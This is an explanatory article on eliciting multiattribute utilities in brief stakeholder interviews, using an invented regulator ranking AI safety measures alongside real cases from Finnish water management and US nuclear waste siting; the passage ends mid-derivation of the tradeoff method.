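# Eliciting multiattribute utilities in short stakeholder interviews to rank AI safety measures

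## The problem and the additive model

Multiattribute utility measurement is a family of techniques for comparing options that differ in several respects. It belongs to decision analysis, which helps people make hard choices by splitting each choice into smaller judgements. In a process called elicitation, an analyst asks a person what matters in the decision, how good each possible result would be, and how much of one advantage the person would give up to gain more of another. The analyst then uses the answers to compute a score for every option and ranks the options by score.

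Companies that build AI systems and the public bodies that oversee them use inspections, restrictions and monitoring to try to keep those systems from causing serious harm. They do not have the money or staff for every possible safety measure, so they have to decide which come first.

### Why risk reduction cannot settle the order

An invented example shows the difficulty with the simplest ranking method, which is to sort the measures by how much harm each one prevents. A regulator is considering four measures for developers of large AI systems. Under audits, outside inspectors examine a system before its launch. Under staged release, the developer opens a new system to a few users before the public. Incident reporting requires the developer to tell the regulator when something has gone wrong. Misuse monitoring requires the developer to watch how customers use the system and cut off those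 who abuse it.

| Measure (invented figures) | Cut in severe incidents | Cost per year | Delay to release | Share of compliance outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | 30% | $60m | 8 weeks | 80% |
| Staged release | 20% | $20m | 12 weeks | 50% |
| Incident reporting | 5% | $10m | 0 weeks | 50% |
| Misuse monitoring | 25% | $35m | 3 weeks | 20% |

Audits prevent the most incidents, five percentage points more than monitoring, but they cost $25m a year more and delay a release by five more weeks. Outsiders can check most of what a developer does to comply with an audit rule, but very little of what it does to monitor misuse. The regulator can't determine from more facts about incidents whether the extra safety and better checking are worth the extra money and time. Ranking the measures by risk reduction alone still answers that question, because it gives money, time and checking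 zero value.

The two kinds of question need different people. An expert can estimate that audits would cut severe incidents by 30%. Stakeholders, the people or groups whose preferences are to count in the decision, have to say how much that cut is worth. For AI safety measures, these might be officials, executives or representatives of the public. There are few of them, and they have other work. In *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis for Complex Public Decisions*, Danielson (2009) says governments seldom use such methods partly because of the extra time and effort and the mental strain of stating weights. He thinks this strain can be heavy for both experts and laypeople.

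### How long the questions take

Much of the practical experience with long interviews comes from Finnish water management. Marttunen and Hämäläinen (1995), in *Decision analysis interviews in environmental impact assessment*, described 59 interviews on two water projects. In a decision analysis interview, an analyst sits with one stakeholder at a computer and enters the answers into a model of the decision. Marttunen (2011), in *Interactive multi-criteria decision analysis in the collaborative management of watercourses*, brought the total to 133 interviews in five projects between 1989 and 2006 (35, 24, 20, 36 and 18 respectively). In the last two projects, the stakeholders used a spreadsheet to work out the lake levels they wanted, so they did more than rank a given list.

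Well before the interview, analysts held a meeting to demonstrate the approach, then sent each participant a workbook that described the options and their effects and asked how important each attribute was. At the interview, the analyst went over these answers, asked for the reasons behind them and showed the resulting weights as bars on the screen. The participant could revise anything that looked wrong, and they continued until the participant accepted the outcome. Most sessions ended with a sensitivity analysis, which checks how the ranking changes when the inputs change.

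In a later study in the same tradition, *A decision analysis framework for stakeholder involvement and learning in groundwater management*, Karjalainen, Rossi and colleagues (2013) interviewed 19 people about land use around the Rokua esker, a sandy ridge in northern Finland that holds a large body of groundwater. Three of them came from one organisation and gave their weights jointly, which left 17 sets of weights. The interviews lasted between one and a half and four and a half hours, even though the problem had only three options and six attributes. The interviewees had also received an information package beforehand, and the researchers had presented the estimated effects at a workshop.

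The researchers spent the first half of each interview explaining the approach, the case and the model. If "half" is meant literally, stating preferences and discussing the results took from about 45 minutes to two and a quarter hours. All the interviewees ended up ranking the active restoration of drained peatland first, although their weights differed, so someone who wanted only to identify the best option could probably have stopped much sooner. But Karjalainen and colleagues were also testing whether the process helped people understand the groundwater problem and one another, and people might have understood less if the interviews had been an hour shorter.

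Interviews are also a small part of the total effort. In Marttunen's projects, a steering group of stakeholders typically met about ten times for four to six hours, or 40 to 60 hours for a member who attended every meeting. In *Lectio praecursoria*, the lecture that opened his thesis defence, Marttunen (2011) counted more than a hundred meetings and workshops over the five projects and said that most of the time had gone into framing the problem, assessing the effects and writing the workbooks. Other designs interview the same people repeatedly. Hostmann (2005) conducted three phases of interviews with a total of 26 stakeholder representatives about the restoration of the river Thur.

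Some formats use fewer resources than interviews. Oppla, a European online platform on nature-based solutions, orders the formats by how much contact they involve: analysis by experts alone, questionnaires, facilitated group workshops, and structured individual interviews. More contact tends to make participants more committed, but it also uses more resources.

Expert analysis takes no stakeholder time, but the experts then have to make up the stakeholders' weights, which are what is in dispute. Questionnaires reach many people at little cost, but Marttunen noticed that people answered more carefully with an analyst beside them than alone. An analyst in the room can also catch a misunderstood question.

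Workshops collect several people's answers in one sitting. Karjalainen and colleagues saw them as a workable substitute where interviews demand too much, but warned that some participants stop following and that an analyst will find it harder to spot biased answers in a room of 7 to 20 people. Workshops also take time. Vallius (2015) put the extra work involved in working with an assessment group on a large wind park at about 50 hours, plus travel to six extra meetings. A workshop saves the analyst from repeating the same session many times, but it helps participants much less because each still has to sit through the whole session.

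An individual interview with a stakeholder who can spare an hour or less therefore has to leave out most of the usual content. Analysts can settle the options and attributes and send the explanation beforehand. Marttunen notes that one person can even structure the problem, rate the options and state weights in a single session. Analysts have to save the rest of the time by asking fewer questions.

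The first Finnish projects used the analytic hierarchy process, in which a person compares attributes two at a time. Comparing every pair of n attributes takes n(n − 1)/2 judgements, which is 6 for four attributes and 45 for ten. Grouping the attributes reduces this number, but Marttunen still found the process too laborious for problems with many attributes, and the many comparisons frustrated participants. His later projects switched to direct ratings, a much older method.

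### From gambles to ratings

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the theory of multiattribute choice in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). Many of the questions analysts use to apply it involve hypothetical gambles. In the invented example, an analyst might offer a regulator a choice between a guaranteed result, say a 20% cut in severe incidents at $35m a year, and a gamble that yields a 30% cut at $10m with probability p and otherwise a 5% cut at $60m. The regulator has to name the p at which the two seem equally good. The analyst then asks more questions of this kind.

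The psychologist Ward Edwards doubted that busy decision makers would take this seriously. His alternative, the Simple Multiattribute Rating Technique (SMART), dates from 1972, though later writers usually cite his 1977 article *How to Use Multiattribute Utility Measurement for Social Decisionmaking*. SMART replaces the gambles with ratings. The stakeholder ranks the attributes by importance, gives the least important one 10 points and scores the others against it, so that 45 points means four and a half times as important. The analyst divides each score by the sum of all the scores to get weights, then rates every option from 0 to 100 on each attribute. An option's total is the sum of its ratings, each multiplied by the attribute's weight.

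*Application of a Simple Multiattribute Rating Technique to Evaluation of Nuclear Waste* (Otway and Edwards, 1977) reports an early trial of the two approaches with ten technical specialists from eight countries who were attending a meeting on nuclear waste disposal. The researchers tried to persuade some of them to answer gamble questions, but dropped the gambles when the specialists objected that they were abstract, difficult and unrealistic. The same group completed the whole exercise using ratings. They agreed on seven attributes and gave their weights on two different days.

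This is good evidence that even willing technical people may not answer gamble questions. We can't tell from it which approach would have led to the better site, since nobody completed the gambles and the sites were hypothetical. Otway and Edwards wanted readers to treat the site data only as an illustration. The case for any shortcut depends on whether a crude model causes more error than a long and tiring interview, a question they raised and said no one had yet studied empirically.

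Even ratings become tiresome if the list is long. *Multiple Attribute Method for Decision Making*, a set of course notes on a 1975 chapter by Peter Gardiner and Edwards, gives the rule of thumb that eight attributes are plenty and fifteen are too many. In the chapter's example, people judged 15 hypothetical requests for building permits on the California coast. When they judged each request as a whole, those who favoured conservation and those who favoured development disagreed modestly about the order. Most of the disagreement went away when they rated the requests attribute by attribute. According to the notes, this is because a person judging a request as a whole tends to focus on the few points that touch a strong conviction.

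### The additive model

An option is one of the things to rank, here a safety measure or a way of deploying an AI system. An attribute is a measurable way in which options differ that someone cares about, such as cost or delay. Its range is the distance from the worst to the best level among the options being considered. In the example, cost ranges from $60m to $10m a year.

Ranges are easy to set badly. For the risk of an earthquake at a waste site, Otway and Edwards defined the worst level as a significant earthquake that was certain to happen every year. They later called this questionable because nobody would seriously propose such a site, so part of the scale was unused.

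A value function gives the worth of each level of an attribute, from 0 for the worst level to 1 for the best. The simplest is a straight line:

v = (level − worst level) / (best level − worst level)

An audit delays a release by 8 weeks. The worst delay on the scale is 12 weeks and the best is none, so the audit's value on delay is (8 − 12) / (0 − 12) = 0.333.

An attribute's weight is how much moving it from its worst level to its best is worth, relative to the same move on the other attributes. The weights sum to 1. Suppose an interviewer asks the regulator how much each move is worth and obtains weights of 0.50 for the cut in incidents, 0.25 for cost, 0.15 for delay and 0.10 for outside checking. The first two weights mean that going from a 5% to a 30% cut in severe incidents matters twice as much to the regulator as saving $50m a year.

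The additive model puts the pieces together. An option's total is the weighted sum of its values on the attributes:

V = Σ wᵢ × vᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of attribute i and vᵢ the option's value on it. The rule is sound only if the trade-off a person would accept between two attributes stays the same whatever the levels of the rest. Analysts often take this for granted; Karjalainen and colleagues say openly that they did not test it.

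A value function ranks results that are certain. A utility function also ranks gambles, by their expected utility, so it expresses a person's attitude to risk. Older writing uses the terms loosely, and what Otway and Edwards call utilities are values in this sense, because they come from ratings that involve no gambles.

With straight-line values for all four attributes, the example gives these totals:

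| Measure (invented figures) | Incidents (weight 0.50) | Cost (0.25) | Delay (0.15) | Outside checking (0.10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | 1 | 0 | 0.333 | 1 | 0.650 |
| Misuse monitoring | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.638 |
| Staged release | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.550 |
| Incident reporting | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.450 |

The full sum for audits is 0.50 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.15 × 0.333 + 0.10 × 1, or 0.50 + 0 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.650. Audits rank first despite being the most expensive of the four measures because, in an additive model, a good level on one attribute can make up for a bad level on another.

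The regulator's order happens to match a ranking by risk reduction alone, but a small change in the weights would alter it. Moving 0.01 of the weight from outside checking to cost puts monitoring ahead of audits, 0.6425 to 0.640. Few people could say after one hour of questions, or even four, whether their weight on cost is 0.25 or 0.26.

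## Choosing attributes and testing whether they can be added

The totals in the invented example depend on the list of attributes as well as the weights. If the regulator drops outside checking and keeps the other three weights in the same proportion, monitoring scores 0.708 and audits 0.611. The top two swap places, and the gap between them is nearly eight times as wide as before. Whether outside checking belongs on the list depends on why the regulator cares about it.

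### Ends, means and scales

In decision analysis, an objective is something a person wants from a decision, and an attribute measures how far an option achieves it. Some objectives, such as fewer deaths, are ends, which people want for their own sake. Others, such as more audits, are means, which people want because they lead to something else. To tell them apart, an analyst keeps asking "Why does that matter to you?" until the person has no further reason to give. A stakeholder who wants more audits might answer first that developers would then fix faults before launch, and next that fewer people would get hurt, which is an end.

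Anyone who lists both a means and its end counts the same benefit twice. In the example, the experts' 30% for audits already includes the incidents that outside checking would prevent. If the regulator wants checking only for that reason, audits get 0.50 for preventing incidents and another 0.10 for one of the ways they prevent them. The extra 0.10 puts audits first, and the analyst should remove it. But if the regulator also thinks the public is entitled to know whether companies obey the rules, however many incidents this prevents, checking is an end and its weight should stay. The same objective can be a means for one person and an end for another, so the analyst has to ask each stakeholder why they want it.

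In *Conflicting Objectives in Decisions*, Bell, Keeney and Raiffa (1977) want attributes to be relevant, inclusive, nonoverlapping and operational, and note that more than one list can qualify. An inclusive list is hard to keep free of overlap, since each attribute an analyst adds for completeness may repeat part of another. If the analyst splits one objective into several attributes, people also tend to give the parts more total weight than they would give the whole.

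Each attribute also needs a scale. A natural scale counts something directly, such as lives saved or dollars spent (Wang and Bier, *Using Preference Orderings to Make Quantitative Trade-Offs*). If nothing suitable can be counted, the analyst writes a constructed scale, a short list of levels described in words. The US Department of Energy (1986) published one for harm to wildlife when it ranked five possible sites for an underground store of highly radioactive waste. A site scores 0 if it would lose no productive wetland and no members of a rare species live there. It scores 1 if it would lose 320 acres of wetland. It scores 5, the worst score, if it would lose 640 acres and 50 members of rare species live there.

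Constructed scales can contain value judgements. On this one, a site scores 2 either for losing 640 acres of wetland or for having 30 members of rare species on it, so whoever wrote the scale judged the two equally bad. A stakeholder might disagree, so an interviewer should read out the descriptions before asking for weights.

Natural scales can measure the wrong thing. The Department wanted to limit illness and death after the store closed, but it measured how much radioactive material would escape, in multiples of the legal limit. A board of the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the method and recommended comparing how the material might travel from each site. The Department replied that the likely routes were wells and boreholes, and that it had evaluated both. Counting the audits an AI developer passes has a similar problem. The count is easy to make, but it is only an indirect measure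 of the harm that people want to prevent.

### Questions for experts and questions for stakeholders

Experts should answer questions of fact and stakeholders should answer questions of value, but labels such as "effectiveness" and "feasibility" mix the two. Someone who gives monitoring 7 out of 10 for effectiveness has combined an estimate of how many incidents it would stop with an opinion about which incidents matter most. Someone who gives it 4 for feasibility may think it costs too much, developers would resist it or the technology is not ready. An analyst who has only the score can't tell which reason applies, or work out what the score should be if the cost halved. If cost is also a separate attribute, the analyst may count it twice.

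It is better to ask experts to estimate the percentage by which a measure would cut severe incidents, its cost in dollars and the delay in weeks. If the measure might not work at all, experts can be asked for the probability that it does. Leaving these estimates to experts also shortens the stakeholder's interview.

The Department of Energy's *A Methodology for Aiding Repository Siting Decisions* (1985) assigned questions of fact to technical experts and questions of value to policymakers, who were to consider what stakeholders wanted. In the analysis, six panels of specialists estimated how each site would perform, and four senior managers supplied the values. Until the analysts combined the panels' formal estimates with the managers' trade-offs, neither group knew the other's. This made it hard for anyone to adjust an answer to favour a particular site. But all four managers worked in the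 office that ran the waste programme, and people living near the sites could influence the values only indirectly, for example by commenting on the guidelines from which the Department took its objectives.

### Objectives that people forget

Analysts often list attributes by asking people what they want, but people leave a lot out. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) reports three studies with business students. The students first tried to write down every objective relevant to an important decision of their own. They then saw a master list of about 30 possible objectives, ticked the ones that mattered to them and marked which of these matched something they had already written.

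| Decision | Students | Objectives ticked (average) | Of these, named unaided | Recognised only on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business school | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Business school, with importance ranked a week later | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Summer internship, after a week to think | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

Many of the missing objectives were important. In the first study, 71% of the students had not named at least one of the five objectives they ranked highest. In the second, the researchers waited a week before asking for the ranking, so that students would be less likely to remember which objectives they had thought of themselves. This time, 79% had missed at least one of their top five, and 35% had missed the objective they ranked first. The internship students were making their decision at the time and had been told to think about it repeatedly, but they still rated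 the objectives they had missed at 6.8 out of 9, against 7.4 for those they had named.

The same paper describes a case closer to a stakeholder interview. Keeney spent about an hour with each of 12 executives at Seagate Software, a new company, discussing only the company's goals. He prompted them with topics such as customers and shareholders, and let them correct a written list afterwards. The combined list had 39 specific objectives, and the average executive had named 14 of them, or 36%.

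These figures probably overstate the problem for an analyst who wants a short list of ends. Bond and colleagues did not separate ends from means, and the internship list included both "enhances my resume" and "improves my attractiveness for full-time job offers", which overlap heavily. The Seagate executives approved the combined list as a group, which is weaker evidence that each held all 39 objectives. The researchers also had no direct evidence that forgetting objectives made anyone choose worse.

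An analyst with one hour can't expect to draw up a good list of attributes from nothing and then obtain weights for it, so it makes more sense to prepare a list from documents and earlier interviews. The stakeholder can spend two or three minutes naming objectives before seeing the list, so that it doesn't limit the answers. Prompts also help. *Improving the generation of decision objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) reports experiments in which people named more objectives, of no lower quality, when they saw category names or when the researchers challenged them to do better and warned that important objectives were missing. The analyst then has to merge overlapping items, because nobody can weight 15 attributes carefully in the time left.

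### Three conditions for adding

Even with a good list of attributes, the additive model fits only if the stakeholder's preferences have the right structure. Decision analysts distinguish three conditions, and an interviewer can quickly test each with one question. The questions below use levels from the invented example.

Two attributes are preferentially independent of the rest if a person's preferences among sure results that differ only in those two do not depend on the levels at which the rest are fixed. The analyst might ask: "With no delay, you would pay up to $25m more a year to raise the cut in incidents from 25% to 30%. Would you pay the same if the release were 12 weeks late?" If there are at least three attributes and every pair is preferentially independent of the rest, an additive value function can rank sure results correctly. The analyst only needs to test the pairs that include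 one chosen attribute, so four attributes take three questions instead of six. A "yes" shows independence only at the levels in the question, but a single "no" disproves it.

An attribute is utility independent of the others if a person's preferences among gambles in which only that attribute varies do not depend on the levels at which the others are fixed. An interviewer could test this by asking, "When the cost is $10m a year, you say a sure 15% cut in incidents is as good as an even chance of a 30% or a 5% cut. Is 15% still the right figure when the cost is $60m a year?"

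Attributes are additive independent if preferences among gambles depend only on the probabilities of each attribute's levels, not on which levels occur together. To test this, the analyst offers two gambles. One gives an even chance of a 30% cut at $10m a year or a 5% cut at $60m. The other gives an even chance of a 30% cut at $60m or a 5% cut at $10m. Both offer the same chance of each cut and each cost, so a person whose preferences meet the condition finds them equally good. Someone who mainly wants to avoid a poor result at a high price will choose the second gamble.

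Additive independence implies utility independence, which implies preferential independence, but not the reverse. An analyst who has one best estimate for each measure on each attribute is ranking certain results, so needs only preferential independence. Additive independence matters when the analyst averages an additive score over several possible results.

### When attributes interact

If every group of attributes is utility independent of the others, the utility function is either additive or multiplicative. The multiplicative form is:

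1 + K u = Π (1 + K kᵢ uᵢ)

Here u is the total utility and uᵢ the utility of attribute i, all running from 0 to 1. The constant kᵢ is the utility of a result that has attribute i at its best level and everything else at its worst. These constants are not weights in the sense used so far, because they need not sum to 1. When every attribute is at its best, u and every uᵢ equal 1, which gives the equation for K:

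1 + K = Π (1 + K kᵢ)

The analyst takes the nonzero solution greater than −1. If the kᵢ sum to less than 1, K is positive and good levels reinforce one another. If they sum to more than 1, K is negative and one good level partly substitutes for another. If they sum to exactly 1, K is 0 and the function is additive.

Take an invented official who cares only about incidents and outside checking, and who values a cut in incidents more when outsiders can confirm that developers are complying. She gives a utility of 0.6 to the best cut with the worst checking, and 0.2 to the best checking with the worst cut. So k₁ = 0.6 and k₂ = 0.2, and:

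1 + K = (1 + 0.6K)(1 + 0.2K) = 1 + 0.8K + 0.12K²

This simplifies to 0.2K = 0.12K², so K = 0.2 / 0.12 = 1.67.

The interviewer could then offer her an even gamble between both attributes at their best and both at their worst. Its expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. An even gamble between the two mixed results has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. She therefore prefers the first gamble, risking the worst of both for a chance at the best of both. An additive function would give both gambles an expected utility of 0.5, whatever the weights.

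Her preferences among sure results are still additive. Taking logarithms of both sides of the multiplicative formula turns the product into a sum that ranks sure results in the same order. With the value functions adjusted to match, her weights are ln 2 / ln 2.67 = 0.71 for incidents and 0.29 for checking. The analyst needs the multiplicative form only for choices between gambles.

An interaction can also mean that the list of attributes is wrong. The official may want outside checking partly because she doubts the estimated cut in incidents. Better estimates that include the risk of cheating might remove the interaction. The Department of Energy planned to redefine its attributes until independence held, or else use a more complex function. Redefining is usually better for a short interview, because a more complex function requires more gamble questions, which the specialists in Otway and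 Edwards's trial would not answer.

### Risks that people refuse to trade

Some people object that the additive model lets money make up for catastrophic risk, which they think nobody should trade off. They could set a minimum threshold on the risk attribute and veto any option below it, however high its total. Or they could give risk lexical priority, which means ranking options by risk alone and using the other attributes only to break ties.

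Lexical priority is hard to apply to uncertain estimates. It ranks audits first in the invented example, and would still do so if audits cost a billion dollars a year and cut incidents by 25.1%, against 25% for monitoring. No expert can estimate such effects to a tenth of a percentage point. Treating small differences as ties can make the ranking circular. If differences of five points or less count as ties and the cheaper measure wins a tie, then monitoring beats audits, staged release beats monitoring, and audits beat staged release, so no measure comes first.

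Thresholds do not cause circular rankings, but somebody has to choose the number. Requiring a risk reduction of at least 10% removes only incident reporting, while requiring at least 26% removes everything except audits. Whoever picks 26% has decided that the extra safety is worth an extra $25m a year and five more weeks, perhaps without looking at either figure. If a stakeholder refuses to accept any risk of catastrophe, every option fails, because neither the listed measures nor doing nothing brings the risk to zero.

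Defenders of thresholds can reply that laws often use them, that a limit takes a minute to state, and that it stops many small conveniences from outweighing a disaster. They are also right that attributes can interact, because money saved is worth much less to people after a catastrophe. The additive form misses this, although a multiplicative one can include it without any veto. In an interview, it is reasonable to ask whether there is a level the person would reject whatever the other results, remove the options at that level or worse, and ask about trade-offs among the rest. The analyst can then move the limit a little to see whether the top option changes.

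### Packages of measures

The official's preferences involved an interaction between attributes. Measures can also interact in their effects, which is a question for experts. A regulator rarely adopts just one measure, and the combined effect of two may be more or less than the sum of their separate effects.

The best package need not consist of the measures that rank highest individually. In the invented example, audits and monitoring are the top two. If they catch exactly the same faults, adopting both cuts severe incidents by 30%, the same as audits alone, and costs $95m a year. If staged release, which ranks third, catches faults independently of audits, those two together would cut incidents by 1 − 0.70 × 0.80 = 44% and cost $80m a year. The second package delays a release longer, but it does better on incidents and cost, which matter most to this regulator.

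The solution is to treat each package as an option. Four measures make 15 possible packages and ten make 1,023, but the experts do most of the additional work. A stakeholder's values for single measures also apply to packages, as long as the questions cover the wider ranges that packages span. For example, all four measures together cost $125m a year, well above the original range of $10m to $60m.

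Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026), in *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, did this for the energy supply of a German university campus. They interviewed eleven stakeholders about their objectives, generated 691 energy systems with a computer model, and evaluated the whole systems against the stakeholders' preferences. Their method calculates a system's attribute levels from the contributions of its parts, which avoids assessing hundreds of systems one by one. The same calculation works well for the cost of safety measures, but it would overstate their effect on incidents wherever two measures catch the same faults.

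### The dispute over the nuclear waste sites

Most of these problems arose in a real decision, the ranking of nuclear waste sites. Merkhofer and Keeney (1987), in *A Multiattribute Utility Analysis of Alternative Sites for the Disposal of Nuclear Waste*, evaluated five sites to help the Department of Energy choose three for detailed underground study, which could cost up to $1bn a site. The Department had first tried three simple scoring methods. Reviewers objected that two lacked a firm theoretical basis and that the Department had not followed the proper formal procedure for the third.

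The new analysis had 16 attributes. Two measured releases of radioactive material after the store closed, one for the first 10,000 years and one for the period up to 100,000 years. The other 14 covered the time before closure: eight for health and safety, three for the environment, one for social and economic effects and two for cost. The four managers who supplied the values also helped verify the independence assumptions. The analysts calculated separate utilities for the periods before and after closure, multiplied each by a weight and added them.

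All five sites scored between 99.76 and 99.99 out of 100 on safety after closure, so the attributes before closure settled the order. Department of Energy's *Recommendation by the Secretary of Energy of Candidate Sites for Site Characterization* (1986) gives these rankings, with 1 as the best:

| Site | Overall | Health and safety before closure | Environment and society | Cost | Before closure, without cost |
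|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yucca Mountain, Nevada | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Richton Dome, Mississippi | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Deaf Smith County, Texas | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Davis Canyon, Utah | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Hanford, Washington | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

The Radioactive Exchange's *WA, NV, TX Selected for 1st HLW Repository* (1986) reported that Energy Secretary Herrington announced on 28 May that he had picked Yucca Mountain, Deaf Smith County and Hanford. His choice included the site ranked last and left out the site ranked second.

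The Secretary's main argument was that cost had too much influence. The siting guidelines put cost among the least important considerations, the cost estimates were preliminary, and Hanford ranked first on the pre-closure attributes when cost was excluded. The Academy's board had also noticed that the result depended heavily on cost, and took this as further evidence that the method was useful mainly for clarifying the factors in a decision and should not be used to make the decision itself. *Analysis of MUA Decision Methodology*, a later critique, also found that construction cost drove the result.

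An attribute can decide a ranking without a large weight if the options differ enough on it. The sites' costs differed a lot, but their long-term safety hardly differed, so even a large weight on safety could not separate them. If the managers had valued money too highly, the consistent remedy was to correct that value and recalculate, because leaving cost out would value money at zero, which nobody had proposed.

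The guidelines also gave long-term safety priority over everything else, and the Secretary relied on this when he set cost aside. But strict lexical priority would have eliminated Hanford, which had the highest expected releases of the five sites, at 0.002 of the legal limit compared with 0.0001 for the lowest. He judged the difference too small to matter, which was sensible but still a trade-off. Twelve of the guidelines also contained conditions that would disqualify a site outright, but the Department found no evidence that any of the five met one, so these vetoes did not narrow the choice.

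A better argument for the Secretary's choice was that he was choosing three sites to study, and the studies would cost about the same everywhere. The country would pay Hanford's high construction costs only if it later decided to build there. The three sites also had to be suitable as a set. Richton Dome and Deaf Smith County, two of the top three overall, are both in salt, so a flaw common to salt sites could have ruled out both. The Secretary's three were in different kinds of rock. The Department of Energy had acknowledged that the three best single sites might not make the best combination, and left that comparison to a separate report. There were only ten possible sets of three, few enough to score each one as an option. Congress amended the law in 1987, which made the ranking moot.

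## Value and utility over a single attribute

The totals in the invented example assume that every value function is a straight line. For the cut in severe incidents, this means going from 5% to 10% is worth as much to the regulator as going from 25% to 30%. Nobody has asked the regulator whether that is true. Asking takes a few minutes per attribute, so an analyst with an hour has to decide which attributes to ask about and how to word the questions.

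### Bisection and direct rating

Bisection finds the level whose value is halfway between those of two others. The analyst gives the worst level, a 5% cut, a value of 0 and the best level, a 30% cut, a value of 1, then asks, "What cut would give you half the improvement of going from 5% to 30%?" Suppose the regulator answers 12%. That level gets a value of 0.5. The level halfway in value between 5% and 12% gets 0.25, and the one halfway between 12% and 30% gets 0.75. The analyst draws a curve through these three points and the two endpoints. As a check, the analyst can ask for the level halfway in value between the 0.25 and 0.75 levels, which should be 12% again.

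In direct rating, the stakeholder scores the levels without looking for a midpoint. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, borrow a textbook example about a doctor comparing job offers in five cities. She gives her favourite, San Francisco, 100 points and her least favourite, Ann Arbor, 0. Boston gets 60, Los Angeles 40 and Chicago 15. The gaps between scores matter as well as their order, so moving from Boston to San Francisco (40 points) is a bigger improvement for her than moving from Ann Arbor to Chicago (15 points).

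Ratings suit attributes that have no natural scale, and they are quick when there are few options. In the invented example, the regulator would only have to rate cuts of 20% and 25%, because the other two measures are at the ends of the range. But if experts later lowered their estimate for monitoring to 22%, the analyst would have to ask the regulator again or guess, whereas with a curve the analyst could read off the new value.

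### What "half the improvement" means

Both methods involve asking people how much better one result is than another. Some economists distrust such questions because no choice a person makes could reveal the answer. Smith and Dyer cite Mark Machina, who wrote that he would respond to such a question by asking what it meant. In Dyer's experience, though, people are quite willing to compare improvements.

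Smith and Dyer call a value function measurable if it correctly ranks both the options and the improvements from one option to another. Analysts who obtain a curve for each attribute separately and then add the curves usually assume measurability without saying so. Justifying this assumption requires difference independence as well as preferential independence. Difference independence means that a change in one attribute produces the same size of improvement whatever the levels of the others.

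In their example, a person values a life by multiplying its quality, the square root of its length in years and a function of what the person can consume. Quality runs from 0.2 to 1 and length from 0 to 50 years. If an analyst asks which quality is halfway in value between 0.2 and 1, the natural answer is 0.6. But an improvement in quality is worth more to this person in a longer life, so difference independence fails. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum that can still rank the options correctly, but the midpoint for quality is then 0.447. An analyst who adds curves built from answers like 0.6 may rank the options wrongly.

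Trade-offs give the correct midpoint. Starting from 50 years, this person would give up 40 years to raise quality from 0.2 to 0.447, and the same number to raise it from 0.447 to 1. Finding the midpoint and the number of years at once is hard, and Smith and Dyer know of only one application that used this method.

It is much easier to use a trade-off to check a midpoint the stakeholder has already given. The regulator's weights are 0.50 for the cut in incidents and 0.25 for cost. If 12% is the midpoint, each half of the incident range is worth 0.25, as much as the whole cost range. The regulator should then accept an extra $50m a year to go from 5% to 12%, and the same amount to go from 12% to 30%. If the regulator would pay $50m for the lower half but only $30m for the upper half, the true midpoint is below 12%. This check also partly answers the economists, since a regulator could face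 such a choice in practice.

### Certainty equivalents and probability equivalents

A utility function has to rank gambles, so analysts usually elicit one by asking about gambles. To find a certainty equivalent, the analyst offers the regulator an even chance of a 30% or a 5% cut, and varies a sure cut until the regulator finds the two options equally good. The utility of that sure cut is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. Repeating the question with 50-50 gambles between this cut and each end of the range gives the cuts with utilities of 0.25 and 0.75, as in bisection.

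For a probability equivalent, the analyst fixes the sure result and varies the odds. The regulator might compare a sure 25% cut, the estimate for monitoring, with a gamble that gives a 30% cut with probability p and a 5% cut otherwise. If the two seem equally good at p = 0.9, the 25% cut has a utility of 0.9. This method gives utilities for the exact levels the options have. It also keeps an error in one answer from carrying over to the next, as it can with certainty equivalents when the analyst builds later questions from the first answer.

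Smith and Dyer deal only with outcomes that are certain, and a measurable value function does not determine how a person chooses between gambles. Wakker and Deneffe point out in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* (1996) that direct ratings could be any increasing transformation of the person's utilities. Such ratings would put the outcomes in the right order but might not space them correctly.

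Suppose the regulator's midpoint is 12%, the value function is straight on either side of it, and a sure 15% cut seems as good as an even chance of 30% or 5%. The regulator accepts less than the gamble's average cut of 17.5% only because each further cut is worth less. In terms of value, the regulator likes risk, requiring a sure cut with a value of 0.583 to give up a gamble with an average value of 0.5. A certainty equivalent of 10%, which has a value of 0.357, would show a dislike of risk. If certainty equivalents and midpoints agree across the whole range, one curve can serve as both value and utility function.

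### Answers that depend on the form of the question

In theory, certainty and probability equivalents lead to the same utility function. *Sources of Indeterminacy in von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Functions* (Hershey, Kunreuther and Schoemaker, 1981) reexamined 28 curves from five earlier studies of changes in wealth or returns on investment. Other researchers had already divided each curve at a target and classified the two parts. A concave curve, which flattens as results improve, indicates that the person avoids risk, and a convex curve, which gets steeper, indicates that the person seeks it.

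| Question used | Curves | Below the target | Above the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalents | 17 | 16 convex | 13 concave |
| Probability equivalents | 11 | 9 concave | 8 convex |

The form of the question almost predicts the shape. But the studies questioned different people, so something else may have caused part of the gap. In *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, Hershey and Schoemaker (1985) asked the same people linked questions of both kinds, and the answers again differed systematically.

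Wakker and Deneffe compared both forms with a new one, the tradeoff method. Participants imagined that they had one of two diseases, without knowing which, and had to choose between two operations. With the common operation, they would live R years if they had disease 1 and 6 years if they had disease 2. With the new one, they would live r years, fewer than R, or x₁ years. They named the x₁ that made the operations equally good. The researchers then put x₁ in place of the 6 years and asked for x₂ in the same way. If p is the probability of disease 2, the first answer implies:

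p × [u(x₁) − u(6)] = (1 − p) × [u(R) − u(r)]

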